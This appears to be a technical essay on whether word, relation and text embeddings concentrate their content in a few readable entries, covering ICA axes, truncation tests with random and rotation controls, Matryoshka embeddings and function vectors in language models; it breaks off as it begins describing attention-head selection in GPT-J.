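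In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found that word vectors have sources of the first, spiky kind. The median ICA axis had an average fourth power of about 33 for English fastText vectors and about 15 for Chinese. If the vectors had been normally distributed in every direction, all rotations of the whitened vectors would have had the same distribution, and ICA could not have singled out any particular axes.

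### Truncating the same word vectors on different axes

The 2023 study also includes a test similar to Turney's. Yamagiwa and colleagues trained word vectors with 300 entries on a 17-million-word English corpus, whitened them and expressed them on four sets of axes. They truncated each vector to the entries with the largest absolute values and used the offset method to complete the Google analogies, which cover 14 relations. They counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the ten with the highest cosine.

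| Entries kept, out of 300 | ZCA | Principal components | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last row is the same for all four because rotation leaves every full-length cosine unchanged. With ten entries, the ICA axes preserve 69% of the full accuracy and the ZCA axes 19%, so the same vectors could be judged fairly concentrated or highly distributed, respectively, if only one of these sets of axes were tested. With 100 entries, the choice of axes hardly matters.

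Varimax and ICA are similar methods despite the gap in their scores, because both look for axes that produce extreme entries. The ICA program measured extremeness with a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power used in varimax, so a few very unusual words had less influence on its axes. This may partly explain its better result.

Whitening did not cause the ranking. Without it, the full vectors scored higher, at 0.62, and vectors cut to ten entries scored 0.13 on the original axes, 0.19 on principal components, 0.29 on the best of several varimax-like rotations, and 0.41 on the ICA axes.

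The averages hide large differences between relations:

| Relation | 10 entries, ZCA axes | 10 entries, ICA axes | All 300 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Countries and nationality adjectives | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Family terms | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Cities and their states | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Adjectives and comparatives | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
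| Countries and currencies | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Adjectives and their opposites | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

No single number of entries can describe how concentrated the relational content of these vectors is, because it varies by relation. On ICA axes, ten entries are nearly enough for capitals but almost useless for adverbs. The difficulty of a relation does not fully explain this difference, since comparatives are much harder than cities and states when all the entries are available but lose far less to truncation. For currencies, ten entries do better than 300, presumably because the other 290 mostly add noise.

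Lenient scoring may also partly explain the near-perfect result for capitals. Accuracy was already 0.57 with only one entry per word. If the largest entry for *Baghdad* belongs to an axis shared by words about Iraq, that entry could put *Iraq* among the ten nearest words without representing the relation between a country and its capital.

A more basic difference is that Turney truncated vectors that each represented a word pair, while Yamagiwa and colleagues truncated the vectors of single words and computed the relation from what was left. With ten entries per word, the offset between two words can have up to twenty nonzero entries, and the full combination of three words can have up to thirty. The truncation also keeps each word's largest entries, whether or not they matter for the relation. *Quick* and *quickly* probably share most of their large entries, and the offset between them consists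 of what they don't share. This could be why adverbs do so badly. A direct test of relational content would truncate offsets computed from the full vectors.

### Can a person read the axes?

Yamagiwa and colleagues used a word intrusion task to test whether the axes are meaningful. They took the five words with the largest entries on an axis and added an intruder word that ranks in the lower half on that axis but in the top tenth on another. For example, *hamster* should be easy to spot among *windows*, *microsoft*, *linux*, *unix* and *os*. The score is the average distance between the intruder and the top words, divided by the average distance among the top words. A score of 1 means the intruder does not stand out.

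The ZCA axes scored 1.04, principal components 1.13, varimax 1.26 and ICA 1.57. Rotation does not affect distances, so the scores can differ only because each set of axes groups different words together. The original axes group words almost arbitrarily, while the ICA axes group related words, such as *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*. On the ICA axes, *ferrari* has large entries for cars and Italian things, and *kurosawa* has large entries for film and Japanese things.

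But no person took part in this test. It measures whether the top words are close together in the same vectors that produced the axes, which is a reasonable but indirect test of readability. It also does not cover words with middling entries. And the axes describe topics of single words, so being able to read "Italian" and "cars" from *ferrari* does not show that we could read "is the largest" from ostrich:bird.

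Other researchers have built sparse vectors deliberately instead of looking for axes on which existing vectors happen to be sparse. In sparse coding, one approximates each vector $x$ by a combination of directions $d_1,\dots,d_m$ and chooses both the directions and the weights $a$ to minimize

$$\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_kd_k\Bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{m}|a_k|$$

over the whole vocabulary, with a limit on the length of the directions. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite a line of such work on word vectors going back to 2012, including versions that allow only positive weights and versions that fix the number of nonzero ones.

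One advantage of sparse coding over ICA is that $m$ can exceed the number of entries in $x$. ICA on 300-entry vectors can never find more than 300 components, although a vocabulary surely involves more than 300 topics. However, the directions in sparse coding are no longer perpendicular, so the weights do not preserve cosines as a rotation does. The number of nonzero weights also depends on the chosen $\lambda$, so a finding that twenty weights describe each word is partly a result of that choice. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) point out in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that the sparse autoencoders now used on language models descend from this work.

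### Few entries or few directions?

A set of vectors is sparse on given axes if each vector has only a few nonzero entries, which may be in different positions for different vectors. The set is low-rank if all its vectors lie in a space spanned by a few shared directions. Rotation can destroy sparseness but does not affect rank. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have only one nonzero entry each, but together they span all three dimensions. The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) have no zeros, but they lie on one line, so if the axes are rotated until one runs along that line, each vector has a single nonzero entry.

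LRA's vectors are low-rank but not sparse on the pattern axes. With 100 SVD directions instead of the usual 300, LRA still answered 206 questions correctly (55.1%), compared with 210. With each word pair's 100 largest pattern entries, it answered only 178 correctly. Top-N truncation can keep different entries for each pair and so drop entries that two pairs share. SVD avoids this because it uses the same directions for every pair.

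The content of an LRA vector therefore fits into 100 directions, though it is spread over many patterns. Turney's figure of 300 patterns depends on using patterns as axes, so it does not measure how much information the vectors contain. The vectors are still hard to read, because each SVD direction is a weighted combination of thousands of patterns. A natural next step would be to rotate LRA's 300-entry vectors with ICA and repeat the truncation test. If ten entries per pair came close to the full score, the vectors would be concentrated on the ICA axes, which Turney did not try.

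Low rank can also be a property of one relation. A single direction cannot completely represent a relation such as country to capital, because the offset varies from pair to pair. The offsets of two pairs with the same relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although they are more alike than the offsets of unrelated pairs. Even so, *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) reports that pairs with a common relation lie in a low-rank subspace. The method applies SVD to known examples to find the directions of this subspace, then uses them to discover further facts and to fit vectors for rare words. Such a subspace is evidence that a relation needs few directions. But finding it requires examples of the relation, and each relation gets its own axes, so the method does not provide one set of axes on which all relations are concentrated.

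### A theory in which relations have one large entry

Recent theory suggests why a few directions might be enough. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by $d$ attributes with two values each, such as royal or not royal, and assume that each attribute influences a word's company independently. If $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, relative to chance, is then a product:

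$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}P^{(k)}\bigl(\alpha_i^{(k)},\alpha_j^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. The matrix of these logarithms has a row and a column for every word, but its rank is at most $d+1$. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words but at most nine dimensions. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common and no two attributes are equally strong, each attribute has its own axis, given by one eigenvector of the matrix.

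Suppose that there are only two attributes, royalty and gender, and that royalty has the stronger influence. Apart from a constant part that all words share, the vectors might be as follows:

| Word | Royalty axis | Gender axis |
|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | 1 |
| queen | 2 | −1 |
| man | −2 | 1 |
| woman | −2 | −1 |

King − man + woman is exactly *queen*. Each word has two nonzero entries, but the offset king − queen is (0, 2), which has only one, so a relation can be more concentrated than the words it is calculated from. The offset's nonzero entry is on the axis where the words' entries are smaller. Truncating individual words can therefore erase a relation even when it is concentrated in a single entry. If we keep only the largest entry of each word, *king* and *queen* both become (2, 0), and the difference between them disappears.

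Korchinski and colleagues compared the theory with the co-occurrences of 10,000 words in Wikipedia. Analogies began to work with a small number of eigenvectors. When they used logarithms, accuracy levelled off as they added more eigenvectors, as the theory predicts. They also removed the direct evidence for each relation by deleting the co-occurrences of the pairs that have it, such as *king* with *queen*, and accuracy barely fell. The evidence for the offset must therefore come mostly from how the two words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary. This evidence is spread over thousands of counts but adds up to a few directions. LRA, by contrast, depends on phrases in which the two words of a pair occur together.

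Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model is greatly simplified. It leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that apply only to some kinds of word. Real relations may also change more than one attribute. The theory shows that concentrated relations could arise from ordinary word statistics, but not that ostrich:bird is one of them.

Studies of how such vectors develop during training suggest a similar answer. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves the training equations for a close approximation of word2vec. The model learns perpendicular subspaces one at a time, and when it is trained on Wikipedia, each of the leading subspaces corresponds to a recognizable topic. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) follows two concepts through training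 and across the layers of networks, including some with nonlinear steps.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed training to predict the next word and found axes that were harder to interpret. In a toy language of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest direction separates plants from animals. Weaker directions are harder to name, and recognizable categories often correspond to combinations of signs across several axes. A negative entry on one axis marks animals, negative entries on two mark mammals, and negative entries on three mark cats. A group of entries may therefore be readable even when no single entry is.

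### What would make one set of axes the right one?

In these theories, training does not determine the axes. The formula of Korchinski and colleagues gives equally good word vectors on "any orthonormal basis" (any set of perpendicular axes of length one), and Zhao and Thrampoulidis likewise determine the vectors only up to an unknown rotation. If these theories were complete, the 17th entry of a trained vector would have no meaning of its own, which fits the ZCA axes' score of 1.04 for word intrusion. Real language models depart from this somewhat. The rogue dimensions described above are huge values in single entries, and a random rotation would have spread them over many.

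Named axes are the easiest to justify. In LRA and in count vectors, each axis records something that happened in a text, and anyone can look it up. Polajnar and Clark's results suggest that these axes can also help separate content from noise. On a second collection of 353 rated word pairs, keeping at most 240 of 10,000 context words raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.41 to 0.70. After a random rotation, an accidental co-occurrence would affect every entry instead of one, and discarding small entries would probably no longer help. Still, named axes depend on decisions about what to count, such as Turney's decision to include wildcard patterns in LRA.

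By another possible criterion, the right axes are those on which the vectors need the fewest entries. ICA does well on this criterion, but partly because it searches for extreme entries. With many axes and few vectors, such a search can find structure even in pure noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this unlikely for their vectors, which have 300 axes and 50,000 words per language.

Their better argument is that ICA repeatedly produces the same axes. They applied ICA separately to fastText vectors for seven languages and found matching axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. In later work, Yamagiwa and colleagues found more than 100 axes common to GloVe and four language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Principal components did not match in this way.

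Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this agreement with a translation test. They paired the axes of English with those of five other languages, then looked for each English word's nearest neighbour in the other language. ICA axes gave the correct translation 19.5% of the time and principal components 0.9%. After the researchers scrambled each language's vectors with a random rotation and rescaling, ICA still reached 18.6%, so it recovers much the same axes despite the scrambling. The accuracy of a rotation learned from known translations fell from 85.0% to 18.7%. Its 85.0% on the unscrambled vectors shows that the languages have much in common that matching ICA axes misses. The ICA method also used known translations, to decide which axes to pair.

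Recurring axes are good evidence that ICA finds structure in the data, not just artifacts of the algorithm. They are weaker evidence about relations, because the axes that recur mostly correspond to topics, and axes that describe words well may not describe how words are related.

A concept may have more than one direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that best detects it can be almost perpendicular. Suppose that a model represents "female" by adding (0.1, 1) to a vector and "royal" by adding (0, 1). These two directions have a cosine of 0.995. The dot product with (10, 0) is 1 for "female" and 0 for "royal", so (10, 0) tells them apart perfectly, although it is at 84° to the vector that represents "female". The problem disappears if all of these vectors have lengths close to 1. Without such a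 limit, a relation can have two different correct axes, one for producing it and one for detecting it.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) calls reading a direction as a property "operational, not metaphysical". This seems right for LRA, because its answers depend only on cosines between full vectors. Those cosines are the same on all axes, so the answers can't favour patterns over SVD directions or independent components. Patterns are the best axes for reading phrases, and SVD directions are the best for getting short vectors. Anyone who claims that ten entries are enough, or that 300 are necessary, has to say which axes they mean.

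## What controls does a truncation test need?

A vector can score well on a top-N test after losing most of its entries for two different reasons. Its content may be concentrated in the few entries that remain, or the same content may be repeated across so many entries that almost any of them would be enough. Distinguishing these cases requires a control, such as keeping the same number of randomly chosen entries. Turney did not report such a control for LRA, so the evidence comes mostly from text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole sentences or documents.

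### Deleting half the entries at random

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six embedding programs whose vectors have 384 to 4,096 entries. They used 12 classification tasks and 14 retrieval tasks, in which a program finds the documents whose vectors are most similar to a query's. They deleted a random share of the entries, the same ones from every vector, and repeated this ten times. For comparison, they also used principal component analysis (PCA) to halve the vectors' size. The table gives scores as percentages of the full vectors' scores.

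| Program | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, PCA | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

Except for Contriever's retrieval score, every model kept more than 90% of its performance after a random half of its vector entries was deleted. Results were similar across the ten random draws, and also when the last entries were deleted instead. A score of 97% after keeping only the largest half would therefore be no evidence that the large entries are special.

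Such robustness does not require any entry to be a copy of another. Suppose that the entries of two vectors behave like normally distributed random numbers and that the vectors have a cosine of $c$. If both vectors keep the same $m$ random entries out of $n$, the new cosine typically differs from $c$ by about

$$(1-c^2)\sqrt{\frac1m-\frac1n}.$$

For $c=0.5$ and $n=1{,}024$, the difference is about 0.02 with half the entries and 0.26 with eight. The cosine is a sum of many small products, so a sample of half of them estimates the total well.

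This may be why Takeshita and colleagues had little success with the usual explanations. They compared copies of two models saved at different points in training. The vectors spread out more evenly over time and their entries became less correlated, but half-size vectors kept about the same share of the full score. For one of the models, that share stayed between roughly 98% and 102%, which leaves little variation to explain.

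They also tested whether a few outlier entries with extreme average values determine the results. They deleted the outliers and, as a control, separately deleted the same number of ordinary entries. In five programs, it made almost no difference which entries they deleted. In E5-Mistral, the retrieval score was 0.651 after deleting the 32 outliers and 0.626 after deleting 32 ordinary entries, so the outliers were lowering the score somewhat.

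Takeshita and colleagues propose that many other entries are harmful too. When they deleted each of Contriever's 768 entries in turn, 498 of the deletions raised its average retrieval score. If so, random deletion would remove both harmful and useful entries, and the effects would partly cancel. Two further results support this: deleting only the harmful entries raised Sentence-T5's score above the original, while deleting only the useful ones lowered scores quickly.

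Deleting any one entry from E5-large changed the classification score by less than 0.001, so many entries could look harmful by chance. Takeshita and colleagues also appear to have chosen the harmful entries and tested their removal on the same collections, which makes a positive result more likely. They report that more than 20% of MPNet's entries were harmful in five of 13 collections, but if every entry had an independent 40% chance of looking harmful in each collection, about 22% would do so in exactly five. A fairer test would choose the entries on some collections and test their removal on others.

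### When a high percentage means nothing

Takeshita and colleagues also deleted half the entries of the final internal vectors in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 1%, whichever half they deleted. A long calculation requires many correct predictions in a row, so small errors in each can add up.

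In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, 50.07% of the questions have no answer in the text, so a program that never answers scores 50.07. Both models scored exactly 50.07 after losing either half. For Llama, this was 96.5% of its original score of 51.87, but the halved models probably retained none of the ability that the test measures.

The correction is smaller for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. After losing the first half of its entries, Llama kept 85% of its score but only 77% of its gain over guessing.

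### Some tasks need very little of a vector

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, shortened vectors much further. The programs they tested receive an instruction along with the text, such as to classify a review as positive or negative, so the same text gets different vectors for different tasks. For gte-Qwen2, one of these programs, they compared vectors reduced to their first entries, to random entries, and to principal components. The full gte-Qwen2 vectors have 3,584 entries and score 87.15 on classification and 69.22 on retrieval.

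| Entries kept | Classification: first | Random | PCA | Retrieval: first | Random | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.34 | 72.87 | 84.86 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 85.73 | 85.42 | 85.22 | 4.78 | 5.02 | 15.34 |
| 64 | 87.11 | 86.84 | 85.36 | 56.08 | 54.98 | 56.23 |
| 512 | 87.14 | 87.00 | 85.43 | 67.64 | 67.43 | 68.00 |

With eight entries, classification is nearly as good as with the full vector, but retrieval is very poor. The classification result would look like extreme concentration in the first eight entries if the random control didn't show that eight random entries do just as well.

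Tsukagoshi and Sasano explain the difference between tasks by intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the vectors vary in. They calculated it from each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For gte-Qwen2, it was about 11 with clustering instructions, 22 with classification instructions, 32 for search queries and 36 for the passages to be searched. If vectors vary in only a few directions and those directions cut across all the axes, a few entries will capture most of the variation.

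The scoring methods also differ between classification and retrieval. For classification, Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained a new classifier on the truncated vectors, which could reweight the remaining entries. For retrieval, they used cosine similarity without any retraining. Some of the robustness in classification may therefore come from retraining. A truncation test should keep the scoring method fixed or try both methods.

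Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, reduced the number of bits per entry as well as the number of entries. With two entries of four bits each, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 vectors, but that is enough for these tasks, four of which have only two labels, such as toxic and not toxic. At about the same size, the best retrieval score was 5.9% of the original. The number of entries needed therefore depends partly on how much information the task requires.

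Kisako and colleagues also stored the full vectors of another program, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with a single bit per entry, which records only whether the entry is above zero. This removes all differences in size, but the scores dropped only slightly. For these vectors, the signs of thousands of entries contain most of the information the tasks need, so that information is unlikely to be concentrated in a few large entries.

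### Stable averages can hide large losses

Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, looked at individual words and sentences instead of average scores. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours, truncated the vectors to their leading principal components, and counted how many of the ten were still among the nearest. For three sets of word vectors cut from 200 entries to 32, the average share of neighbours kept was between 26% and 48%. Individual words varied around these averages with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

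The share of a vector's squared length that survives the cut helped predict which items kept their neighbours, but it was not enough on its own. After Loganathan and colleagues controlled for other properties, its correlation with neighbour retention ranged from 0.08 to 0.57 across eight settings. In about half of them, the better predictor was how clearly an item's closest neighbours stood out from slightly more distant ones.

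Truncation also worsened search results. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, cutting a program's vectors from 384 entries to 32 lowered a standard ranking score by 0.19 on average, and queries with very similar documents nearby lost less. Loganathan and colleagues found no such relationship at 32 entries when they tested another program on a medical collection. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for reporting the loss on each item than for any one way of predicting it.

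### Embeddings trained to be cut

In Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, a model learns to make the beginning of each vector useful by itself. If $e_{1:m}$ is the first $m$ entries of a vector and $\mathcal L$ measures the error on the training task, training minimizes

$$\sum_{m\in M} c_m\,\mathcal L(e_{1:m}),$$

where $M$ is a list of lengths, such as 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, and $c_m$ is the weight of each length. The first 64 entries count towards every term in the sum and the last ones only towards the term for the full vector, so the model has a reason to put the most useful information first.

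Matryoshka vectors are a good test of the controls because their training tries to concentrate content in the early entries. But a high score after cutting such a vector doesn't prove that the training caused it. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, trained five language models in two versions that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training, then deleted entries from the end of each vector. The ordinary version almost always did better until about 80% of the entries were gone. Only beyond that did the Matryoshka version have a growing advantage. The early entries of the Matryoshka vectors did vary more from text to text, so the training had changed how the vectors stored information, even though moderate cuts did not show it. These were fairly small models with a simple training recipe, and larger ones may behave differently.

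Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, used two controls that test directly for this kind of concentration. In three Matryoshka models, they measured how often a concept's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category as the concept in an existing classification. They compared keeping the first entries with keeping a random set, chosen by shuffling the entries before cutting, and with keeping the last entries. The first entries did better than both controls in all three models, with the largest advantage at short lengths. At full length, all three methods give the same result because they use the whole vector.

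The shuffled control shows that the learned order matters. The reversed control is stricter at short lengths, because a shuffled set includes some early entries by chance and a reversed set includes none. A high score for the first 64 entries would not have made them special if the last 64 had scored as well. The test covers only categories, so it does not show that early entries would work equally well for other relations.

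### LRA shows signs of redundancy too

LRA's score fell only from 56.1% to 55.3% when Turney rebuilt it with 1,000 patterns instead of 4,000. He kept the patterns that occur with the most word pairs and applied SVD again to the smaller matrix, so this is not quite a random control. Deleting random entries from the finished vectors could lower the score more, but it could also lower it surprisingly little, because the vectors vary in only 300 directions. If LRA with 300 random entries scored close to the 51.3% that Turney got with the 300 largest, his test would provide almost no evidence about the importance of large entries.

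### Deciding what to cut

The conclusion of a truncation test applies only to the vectors and axes tested. For LRA, one could truncate the raw or the smoothed vectors, on pattern axes, SVD directions or independent components. If the word-pair vector is an offset between two words, one should truncate the offset rather than the two word vectors.

The "largest" entries are usually better chosen by absolute value than by signed value. Reversing an offset, from king − queen to queen − king, changes the sign of every entry but not which entries are important, so signed selection would keep different entries for the two directions. Signed selection makes sense if negative values have no meaning of their own, as in vectors that represent counts.

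Turney's test keeps the N largest entries of each vector, which tests whether each vector has a few important entries. To test whether a few axes are important for all vectors, one can instead keep the same set of axes in every vector. This set can be chosen by ranking the axes by their average squared entry over word pairs that are not in the test.

An intermediate option is to let the shared set change from question to question. The method in *Learning to Select* (2026) rates each entry of a search query's vector by how much more it contributes to similarity with relevant documents than with irrelevant ones. A program then learns to predict these ratings for new queries. The simplest equivalent for an SAT question would be to find the stem's N largest entries and keep those positions in all five choices, so no evidence is lost merely because two vectors kept different positions.

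The random control has to match the test in whether vectors keep their own entries or share one set. If every vector kept its own random entries, two vectors would share very few of them and would score badly whatever the entries contained. One shared random set avoids this but makes the comparison too easy. For Turney's version, a fairer control would borrow the positions of the largest entries from another question's stem and choices, which preserves the usual amount of overlap. If borrowed positions do as well as a vector's own, the score comes from patterns that are large in most vectors, not from anything specific to the pair.

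LRA has two columns for every pattern so that the similarity of mason:stone to carpenter:wood equals that of stone:mason to wood:carpenter. A shared random set should keep or delete each pattern's two columns together, or it will break this symmetry.

Finally, the test can truncate only the stem's vector or the vectors on both sides of the comparison. Truncating only the stem tests whether its kept entries are enough to recognize the right pair among complete vectors. Truncating both sides is a harder test, and the right one if the goal is to save storage. The gap between the two scores indicates how much of the loss comes from vectors keeping different entries. If a program uses a filter, as LRA does for near-synonyms, the filter should use full vectors in both tests.

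### Which curves to compare

One should then draw at least three curves over the same values of N, using the same questions:

- the score with the N largest entries;
- the average score with N random entries, over ten or more draws;
- the score with everything except the N largest entries.

The third curve, which shows performance after deleting the N largest entries, tests whether those entries are necessary. If a program does well with only the ten largest entries and equally well without them, they are sufficient but not necessary. One should compare this curve with performance after deleting N random entries, as Takeshita and colleagues did with outliers.

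Even in a vector of random numbers, the largest entries hold more than their proportional share of the squared length, so they might beat the random curve for that reason alone. To help control for this, one can multiply every vector by the same random rotation matrix and repeat the test, keeping the N largest of the new entries. If the original axes do no better than rotated ones, large entries on those axes have no special role.

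Kisako and colleagues made a random rotation matrix by filling a square table with normally distributed random numbers and applying a standard factorisation that yields perpendicular axes. When they repeated their experiments with three different rotations, the scores were nearly the same for most vector lengths but varied more for very short ones. Several rotations are therefore advisable when N is small. The full vectors must score the same before and after each rotation, so comparing the two scores can reveal programming errors.

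### What to report

Scores are easiest to compare as shares of the full vectors' gain over chance, as in the table for Turney's test. For tests like SQuAD 2.0, the chance level should be the score of the best strategy that ignores the question. Studies should also report how many questions the program skipped, since very short vectors often produce ties, and give the score with and without credit for guessing on the skipped questions.

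A paired test is the right way to compare the versions, and the most important comparison is between the top-N and random-N curves. It is also useful to report how often the truncated program gives the same answer as the full one.

One should also record, for each question, the smallest N from which the answer no longer changes. Research on search engines already varies N by query. Earlier versions of a method called DIME rank the entries for each query but use one N for all queries, chosen by trying many values. *Statistical Foundations of DIME* (D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates which entries to keep for each query. The resulting vectors are about 50% smaller on average and work as well.

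If a researcher tries many ways of choosing entries, or picks the best N after seeing the scores, some of the success will be luck. Making these choices on a separate set of questions prevents that. Splitting the 374 SAT questions would leave both halves with low statistical power, so a new test of LRA would ideally use a larger collection.

### How to read the result

The table shows which conclusions the two main curves support at a given N. "High" means close to the full score when N is much smaller than the number of entries.

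| N largest entries | N random entries | What this supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The content needed for the task is concentrated in large entries on these axes | Whether the advantage disappears after a random rotation |
| High | High | The content recurs across many entries, or the task needs very little of it | Smaller values of N, and a harder task |
| Low | Low | The task needs more than N entries, or the important entries are small ones | Larger values of N, other axes, and other ways of choosing entries |
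| Low | High | Large entries are uninformative or misleading, or the vectors keep different positions | A shared set of positions, and the score without the largest entries |

For text embeddings cut to half their length, the random score is high, so only the second and fourth rows are possible. Matryoshka vectors at short lengths resemble the first row, except that entries are kept by position rather than size. For LRA, we have only the first column. It achieved 68% of the full gain at N=10, which is neither clearly high nor clearly low, and we can't tell which row fits without a random score.

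### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the controls work. A stem has the vector (4, 2, 1, 1), whose two largest entries hold 91% of its squared length. The right choice is (4, 1, 1, 1). In question A, the only wrong choice is (1, 3, 3, 0), and in question B it is (3, −1, 0, −3). All three choices have the same length, so ranking them by dot product with the stem gives the same order as ranking them by cosine.

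We truncate only the stem, so each entry we keep adds a fixed amount to the margin, which is the right choice's dot product with the stem minus the wrong choice's. The answer is correct if the margin is positive. In question A, the first entry adds 4 × (4 − 1) = 12, and the others add −4, −2 and 1. In question B, the four entries add 4, 4, 1 and 4.

| Stem entries kept | Question A | Question B | Question A, rotated |
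|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 (the largest) | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | −6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | −3 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 (all but the largest) | −1 | 5 | 5 |

The top-2 test gives the right answer to both questions, with the same margin of 8, but the controls give different results. In question A, only three of the six possible pairs of entries give the right answer, which is no better than guessing, and removing the two largest entries makes the answer wrong. In question B, any two entries give the right answer. The stem and the right choice are the same in both questions, so the difference comes entirely from the wrong choice, and concentration in this sense depends on the comparison, not just on the stem's vector.

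For the last column, we rotated all the vectors in question A. The new first entry is half the sum of the old four. To get each of the other three, we add the old first entry to one of the other old entries, subtract the remaining two, and halve the result. By coincidence, the stem is still (4, 2, 1, 1). The right choice becomes (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) and the wrong one (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, −2.5). The full margin is still 7, but now every pair of entries gives the right answer. The stem's largest entry adds nothing to the margin, because both choices have the same value there. The evidence in question A looked clearly concentrated on the original axes but is spread out on the new ones.

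### Sufficient entries and legible entries

Even a perfect result in the first row of the outcome table would show only that the kept entries are sufficient for the task. They would be legible only if a person could also say what they mean. Two four-bit numbers are sufficient for gte-Qwen2 to classify reviews, for example, but they come from a random rotation of principal components and have no names. Pasin et al. write of the vectors in modern search engines that "We do not know the meaning of the dimensions", or even whether they are all necessary. Truncation can help determine which dimensions are needed, but not what they mean.

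An entry can also be easy to understand but not enough for comparing word pairs. A program that had only the pattern "is the largest" for ostrich:bird could not compare that pair with most others. The name of an entry may also mislead, since smoothing can give a pattern a high value even if it never occurs with the pair.

Kim and Joe's experiment falls in between. They linked the early entries to human-defined categories, which gives the entries a meaning as a group. But they did not name any single entry, and a computer did the comparison, as in the word intrusion test.

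Testing legibility requires showing the entries to people. As in the test of descriptions suggested earlier, participants would choose among an SAT question's five pairs without seeing the stem, but here they would see the names of the stem's N kept patterns. The stem must be hidden because anyone who sees ostrich:bird already knows how the two are related. If people who see "is the largest" and "such as the" choose lion:cat, they have learned something about the relation from the patterns.

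This test needs controls for the same reason truncation does. One group should see no patterns, because some people may guess the answer from the choices alone. A second group should see random patterns that occur with the stem, and a third should see the largest patterns of an unrelated pair. The test would show that the stem's largest patterns help a reader only if people who saw them did better than all three groups. Another group could see the patterns with the highest pertinence.

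The instructions also affect what the test measures. Asking participants for the best answer tests whether the patterns describe the relation, while asking them to predict which pair LRA will choose, including when it is wrong, tests whether the patterns explain the program's behaviour. Participants might do well on the first task and badly on the second if LRA's mistakes depend on thousands of small entries they are not shown.

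## Can the relation vectors inside language models be read directly?

A language model that receives "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" usually continues with "slow". The prompt does not mention opposites, so the model has to infer the relation from the examples and represent it internally. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted this representation as a single vector, which they call a function vector. Adding the antonym vector to the model's activations for a new word, without any examples, often made the model produce that word's antonym. Unlike an LRA vector, which represents the relation in one word pair, a function vector represents a relation that many pairs share. In both cases, one can ask whether a few parts of the vector are enough to identify the relation.

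### Extracting a function vector

GPT-J, the smallest model Todd and colleagues tested, has 28 layers. At every position in a text, each layer adds its results to a running vector, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. The simplest way to look for the antonym relation is to run the model on many prompts that demonstrate antonyms and average the running vectors at the last token. Adding this average at layer 12 made GPT-J produce the right antonym for 24.3% of new words.

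A more selective method works better. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Todd and colleagues searched for the heads that carry information about the task, as follows:

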